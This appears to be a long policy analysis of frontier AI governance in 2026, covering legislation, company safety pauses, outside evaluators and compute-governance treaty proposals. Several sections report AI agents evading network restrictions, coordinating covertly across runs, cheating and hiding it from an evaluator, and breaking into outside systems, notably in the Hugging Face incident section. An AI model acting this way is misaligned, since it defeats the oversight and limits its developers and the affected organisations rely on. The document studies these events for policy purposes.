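A rule that depends on evidence may not become outdated. A duty to report an incident within 15 days applies to any incident, including kinds nobody imagined when the legislature voted. The capability thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI propose may also last, provided somebody runs the tests and accepts the results. Anthropic's own safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, read METR's report and thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Outsiders can't easily check her reading because Anthropic withheld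 much of the evidence. And if METR's tasks are too short to tell the best models apart, a regulator would struggle to apply even a perfectly written capability threshold.

### When governments moved quickly

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its release. It didn't need a new law because European privacy rules cover any technology that handles personal data. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final version into force that August. The US Congress can also act quickly. Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law as of August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes publishing intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, and President Trump signed it that May.

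The administration also acted within months after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), officials had spent months dismissing security concerns about AI, and their statements and actions then changed remarkably. By June, Trump had issued an executive order that gave the government a larger role but did not include the mandatory testing Amodei wanted.

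In a more recent case, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the rule came 18 days after The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. But the House had already voted to close this gap in the rules in 2024.

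In most of these cases the government already had the power to act, or the harm was narrow and easy to picture. Neither applies to a broad law on frontier AI. An executive order is also easier to reverse than a statute, so some of these faster measures are less permanent.

### Amodei's case for waiting, and for no longer waiting

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses", meaning a data centre full of AI systems that outperform human experts. He partly excuses Congress because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have required a lot of pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety practices and incidents,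 and planned to use what everyone learned to design stricter rules later.

He has some experience of this from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He writes that when the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, the least important ones were likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A company can revise its policy much more easily than legislators can revise a statute.

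By June he thought Mythos had provided the evidence by showing that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure, and that governments were responding "at least a year out of step". He asked for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block dangerous models. He also wanted to keep stricter measures in reserve in case AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

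But if lawmakers start only once a danger is demonstrated, and then take two years, models' time horizon will double six more times before the rule applies, a 64-fold increase at the four-month rate. Legislators could avoid much of this delay by creating the agency early and letting it fill in the details as evidence arrives. Amodei's footnote about the 95% is an argument against writing detailed requirements too soon, but not against setting up an institution that can write them.

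His essay also describes the opposite mismatch. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, and he expects AI to produce far more good candidates than those regulators can handle. He wants them to move faster so that people get the benefits. Faster drug approval is compatible with stricter control of AI models, but both need competent agencies with more staff and better tools.

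Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering at the time.

### Washington in December 2026

Six months later there is still no federal law on frontier AI safety. Much of the argument has been about preemption, or whether federal rules should override state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A second attempt, through that year's defence bill, failed in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House proposed a legislative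 framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a preemption statement in July. None of these is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a House draft that would have frozen state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). At one doubling every four months, there would be nine doublings in three years, the same number as in the EU's 63 months at the older rate of one every seven months.

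On 23 July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In a statement released by Rep. Trahan's office, Rep. Houchin cited that week's news that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

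Then the Democrats won both houses in November. Trahan has since outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't signed on, and Trahan hasn't released the full text. The governors want something similar on preemption. They ask Washington to handle national and international risks and leave the states room to govern uses they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

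The new majorities won't be enough on their own. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and far fewer than the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto.

### Slow institutions or reluctant ones

Amodei calls the policy apparatus "slow and rickety", attributing the delay to how institutions work. There is evidence for this. Senate rules require broad agreement, and EU laws need the consent of both the Parliament and the member states. Lau and colleagues cite Semafor's reporting that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. China, where rules can be blocked at fewer points, went from draft to enforcement in only four months.

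But Utah's bill suggests that delay is often a choice. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Its sponsor, Fiefia, belongs to the president's party, and the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In New York, the legislature had already passed its law when the change of start date delayed it by about nine months.

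EU institutions took over three years to bring the AI Act into force and about eight months to postpone part of it. The technical standards weren't ready, and the Commission said companies needed the delay for that reason, but critics saw a concession to industry. A postponement is much easier to draft than the Act itself, so the difference in speed isn't all due to willingness.

Congress has also agreed on the physical side of AI. On 3 December Trump signed a bipartisan law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure, which the White House says will allow more data centres (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The law came after years of argument in Congress about permits, so it wasn't fast, but it shows what kind of AI legislation could pass.

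The technology industry's lobbyists also lose. They failed twice to get a freeze on state laws through Congress, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after the industry's trade group asked him to veto it. Companies reasonably complain about having to follow dozens of different definitions and duties. But a law is easier to block than to pass when institutions have many veto points, so a company that wants no federal rules needs to win at only one of them. Failing to get preemption left the industry subject to state laws it disliked but free of binding federal limits.

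### What would show the gap closing

The clearest sign that governance is keeping up would be a shorter interval between the first demonstration of a danger and a binding duty on companies. Mythos appeared in April 2026. If a federal law took effect in April 2027, the interval would be about three doublings at the four-month rate, matching California's. If the law took effect in 2029, the interval would be about nine doublings.

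A regulator that updated its rules without waiting for legislators would be even better evidence, because it could make the next update just as quickly. The European Commission could do this by revising its compute threshold as methods improve. It would also have to use its new powers over general-purpose models, by demanding changes or imposing fines, since companies may treat unused powers as a formality. Another test is whether the EU applies its high-risk duties on the new date, December 2027, or postpones them again.

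Measurement has to improve as well. Regulators would need access to the strongest models before release, and tests hard enough to distinguish between them. Even METR has trouble making tests that hard, and it got pre-release access at Anthropic by invitation.

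## Whether companies hold back at a cost

Without a federal law on frontier AI safety, American developers have mostly had to restrain themselves. They have promised to do so since 2023, and in 2026 some paused.

### The pause nobody took

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Lawfare explains that no lab could be confident the others would pause too, and that each may have kept going because it thought itself more careful than its competitors. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

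Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a draft of the letter, not announcing a pause. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that has paused from one that has no training run planned.

### Safety frameworks and their exits

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy three days before the six months would have ended. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three rely on conditional promises. The company names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the company must have certain safeguards before releasing it or, for the worst dangers, before developing it further. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards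 weren't ready. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies told governments that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model at all.

A company with such a framework loses nothing unless its safety work falls behind, so the framework is easier to commit to than a six-month pause. But the company writes the framework, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can change the rules.

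The frameworks soon included exceptions for competition as well. Anthropic's 2024 version said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. OpenAI's 2025 version let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

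One company can reasonably reserve the right to relax its precautions if an equally dangerous model is already available, since they would then achieve little. But if every company does this, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If it had such a lead, it would still delay work until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost the lead. The company also committed to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

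Anthropic's main reason was that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also argued that tests for dangerous capabilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

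Anthropic made a similar argument in June. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that a pause by one developer would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. In the same week, OpenAI also gave a reason why it shouldn't have to hold back first, writing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

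In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had kept Mythos from release between February and June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, quotes him. This is the longest delay that any of these companies has described, and it began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge.

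### The Hugging Face incident

Most of the later pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) draws on an account by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents had been using, but the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. A METR investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

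Other companies then disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 evaluation records and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and by Google in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. The UN panel concluded that stopping the OpenAI incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

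The incident also changed the companies' incentives. A developer whose model breaks into another business risks lawsuits, investigations and the loss of customers. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that holds back a model capable of such an attack may be avoiding a loss rather than showing restraint in the strict sense of giving up an advantage.

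### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 18 August it said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

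OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and began releasing it two days later, reserving its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The framework affected how OpenAI released the model but didn't stop the release.

A second, broader pause came within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, by 25 September, said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Work on less capable models could continue. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident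 in additional safeguards.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up sales of a nearly finished product, which cost it more than a short pause in training would have. But many customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

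Altman had also put off OpenAI's stock market listing earlier that month. Berkowitz reports that Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and was better off doing it as a private company.

Meta may have held back a product too. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

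### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic's first response to the summer's incidents was modest. It said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step, but he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

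Anthropic's larger step was to move the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced it on 30 November and said no incident had prompted it. The company wanted more time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the first group's move is indefinite. These reassignments may be a bigger sacrifice than delaying the release, because the company can't easily make up the lost capability research.

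The exceptions are large, though. Smaller-scale internal research and development continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of some new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but it has kept updating the models it already sold. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos followed on 9 November.

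Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already listed the delay, of "more than a month", among the risks to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the delay is harder to dismiss as an invention. But only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests that the company may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway.

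Anthropic is also trying out its 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October, roughly one every six weeks. If each advanced the frontier, a 14-day wait would block its use for about a third of the time until the next one was ready. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would cover the whole interval, so no model could help build its immediate successor unless the company slowed down.

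The wait doesn't apply to safety research, but the company decides what counts as safety research. The distinction can be unclear, since a better way of training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful.

| Act of restraint | Length | What it left out | Prompted by an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | About four months, from February 2026 | Development | No |
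| OpenAI pauses deployment-focused reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August; largest run on hold until 28 August | Other training | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments and external cyber tests | Several weeks in summer | Other training | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | From September, until it trusts its safeguards | Less capable models | Yes |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | The existing GPT-6 Astra | By poor test results |
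| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks, November to January | Smaller-scale research, existing models | No, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days per model | Safety research, older models | No |

### What continued meanwhile

Anthropic's development sped up while Amodei was calling for a slowdown. Much of the doubling that METR measured came from unreleased models that finished training between July and October. These models were therefore in progress during the summer pause, and the last of them may have finished training after the September essay.

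Google also kept going. It released Gemini 4 Neon 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay, and claims the model ranks first on an index of coding agents. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

Competitors had trained these models long before Anthropic's delay, so releasing them could not have been a response to it. A response would show up in the training runs that competitors start in early 2027, but outsiders may not hear about those runs for months.

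### The money

A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). OpenAI's was over $20 billion in 2025 and close to $70 billion by late September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited by Axios for the later figure.

The companies have promised to spend much of this money and more. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that, in the eleven months to August, Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of compute. That is about eight years of revenue at July's rate and more than six times what its record stock offering raised. However, the payments are spread over many years, and revenue is growing fast. A company with these bills needs better products to sell, and chips it has already paid for lose value if they sit idle.

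Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. But on the day Amodei announced the delay, its shares rose about 7% at the open and closed up 15.9%, Ortutay reports. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, down from a peak of $2 trillion on its first day of trading. At that value, a 15.9% rise is worth roughly $200 billion.

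That day's trading doesn't show that investors reward companies for pausing. Anthropic was joining a major share index at the end of the day, which forced index funds to buy its shares. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to break encryption. Still, investors clearly didn't see the delay as a disaster.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%, an invented figure. At July's revenue rate, a six-week delay would cost the company about $1.5 billion, or roughly 0.1% of its market value. The delay wouldn't reduce sales of existing models, but it would cost much more if a rival used the six weeks to get ahead and customers switched to it and stayed.

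### Why no company can slow the others

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. They think investors add to the problem because so much capital already depends on speed that it "will not let the companies slow down".

That seems too strong given the share price, and OpenAI found that it could put off its listing. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News. Investors have so far tolerated delays of a few weeks or months, but nobody has tested how they would react to a delay of a year.

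*Who Can Say No?* asks companies to answer three questions publicly, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down. The questions are who can stop a training run or a release, who outside the company checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. A satisfactory answer needs a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Companies would also publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it.

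Anthropic's delay does fairly well by these criteria. It has dates and a minimum length, and the company's chief executive has put his name to it. But nobody outside the company can extend the delay or require Anthropic to say what standard the January decision must meet. Rosenbacke and colleagues think that a contract could later give an outsider the power to stop a run, and that a law could then make the arrangement permanent.

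### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promise internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast a company may develop AI.

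The accord may have made it harder for companies to back out of outside assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions it alongside the company's own commitment, and OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the accord. But both companies had already promised to admit embedded evaluators on 12 September, so the accord can't be the only reason for the assessments. It could matter more for signatories that had made no such promise.

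### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

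Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and chooses which employees the team may speak to.
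- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work on OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring, but OpenAI concedes that the work is less extensive than METR had proposed.
- Goodfire will study the insides of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

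Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this falls short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but thezvi, a more sympathetic observer, also concludes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI hasn't met the pledge, while praising its choice of assessors.

Apollo did secure one useful right, which is to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affect its conclusions. It can't publish a finding based on employee interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

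METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, which the two organisations arranged separately from the embedded access, shows both the value and the limits of such access. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that the speedup was considerable but less than double. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Without METR's access, nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the figure was to two.

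But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup in AI R&D could show others how to go faster.

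McCandlish has a point, since a safety report that helps every developer speed up would defeat its purpose. The argument is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. An evaluator can check a pause without creating this problem, because knowing whether training has started reveals nothing about the company's methods.

### Real restraint or cheap restraint

On one reading of this record, the companies do hold back, but usually after something goes wrong and not for long. OpenAI stopped training twice after its agents escaped their limits. Both companies interrupted work they considered valuable, and Anthropic reassigned staff its rivals would gladly have hired. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The Mythos delay is the best support for his claim, because it was long, it came before the July attack and, if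 his account is right, Anthropic lost much of its lead as a result.

A sceptic would say that the pauses cost the companies little and help their reputations. Anthropic had reputational reasons to act. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and that a coalition had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Legislators were threatening much stricter rules. In September the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they refused, their calls for pacing would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

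Neither concern for appearances nor willingness to sacrifice fully explains Anthropic's behavior. A company that cared only about appearances would have had little reason to hold Mythos back for months and mention the cost only afterwards. But Anthropic's six-week delay is weak evidence of sacrifice, because sales continued, the company chose its own dates, and OpenAI was losing time to its own safety problems. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act.

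The readings also overlap, because a company can sincerely want to be careful and still choose forms of care that investors and customers will like. That would be some good news, since it means that some incentives favour caution, but it would not show what companies will do when caution becomes expensive.

The most informative evidence would be Anthropic extending a delay after a rival had overtaken it, because the security or alignment of its next model did not meet a standard it had published in advance. METR or another evaluator would have to confirm that training had not begun. Anthropic would wait if its restraint were real, but if it cared only about its reputation, it would declare the standard met and start training.

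January could provide such a test, but only if a competitor is ahead by then and Anthropic's safety work is unfinished. If Anthropic starts on time with the work done, both readings will remain plausible. Its February policy would not require it to keep waiting once it had lost its lead, so a longer delay would go beyond its own rules.

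## Whether control of computing power can hold

Compute governance means controlling AI development through the chips and data centres it requires. If Anthropic starts its next training run early, outsiders will learn of it only from the company or from an evaluator it has let in. Compute governance is appealing because a government that could see what the company's chips were doing could find out without the company's permission.

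### Why chips

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs to frontier AI: compute, algorithms and data. Algorithms and data are information that people can copy and send anywhere, but chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues for MIRI, describes the chip supply chain as of 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, mostly with a process that probably only two or three plants supported. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine those plants depend on, and two or three companies dominated the special memory that AI chips use.

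Nvidia has more competition now. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it helps Google produce, doubled in one quarter of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit). TSMC makes TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips, so manufacturing is still a bottleneck, but anyone trying to track the world's AI chips has many more to follow.

Large clusters of chips are also hard to hide, because they need big buildings and a lot of power. The table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find. It also shows how long each would take to train a model at roughly 10¹⁵ useful calculations per chip per second, the speed their example implies.

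| H100-equivalents | How hard to find | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | May start to be quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | 200 years |

A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is close in size to the hypothetical frontier model described earlier. Training one quickly would require a cluster that intelligence agencies would probably find. But a cluster of 1,000 chips could train the smaller model in under two weeks.

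### A draft treaty, step by step

The draft treaty would require countries to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, who would check that the code used only permitted methods. Smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits are strict. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly to allow for improvements in training methods.

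Each country would then have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) and bring it into a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. They therefore disagree with people who think tracking new chips would be enough because these will soon far outnumber the old ones.

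Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's executive council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could stockpile enough chips to race ahead soon after leaving the treaty.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason for such a cap. In his model, two countries pause AI development while their compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond. The pause stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These numbers are illustrative, but it seems realistic that a pause becomes easier to break if chips keep accumulating.

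People could keep running existing models, so inspectors would need to know what the declared chips were doing. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does, so slow cables between chips can prevent training while allowing inference. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

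Building controls into the chips would make this less intrusive. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that includes caps on the calculations a chip may perform, licences it needs to keep working, and restrictions that let chips connect at high speed only within fixed groups. They compare their scheme to income tax, where the law defines what is taxable, employers withhold the money, and auditors check for cheating. A pause would likewise need clear limits, hardware or sales rules that block most violations in advance, and audits to catch the rest.

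Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that not all of these mechanisms are ready. Scher and colleagues think chip controls that could withstand a capable state are two to five years away, though weaker ones might take only months. The two proposals are not independent evidence that the idea works, because Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from MIRI's researchers, and one member of Al Ramiah's team belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

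### Limits on research

Hardware limits won't hold for long if training methods keep improving. The treaty would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

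This is probably the weakest part of the plan. Millions of people know the basics of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers. A government might also be running secret research. Any country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours if the executive council agreed unanimously. But the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could block action against its biological weapons programme.

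### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Governments show no sign of agreeing to such a treaty soon. In *The Closing Window*, published in August, MIRI's Peter Barnett describes 15 pathways, in four groups, that could make restraint impossible by the time governments want it. He rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult | Almost impossible |
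|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | People find ways to defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | |
| Training limits | | Training spreads over many sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new kinds of AI, or heavier use of inference, make training limits less relevant |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can operate autonomously |
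| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes | |

The pathways also make each other worse. For instance, if thousands of chips are missing, every improvement in algorithms means that whoever has those chips could do more with them.

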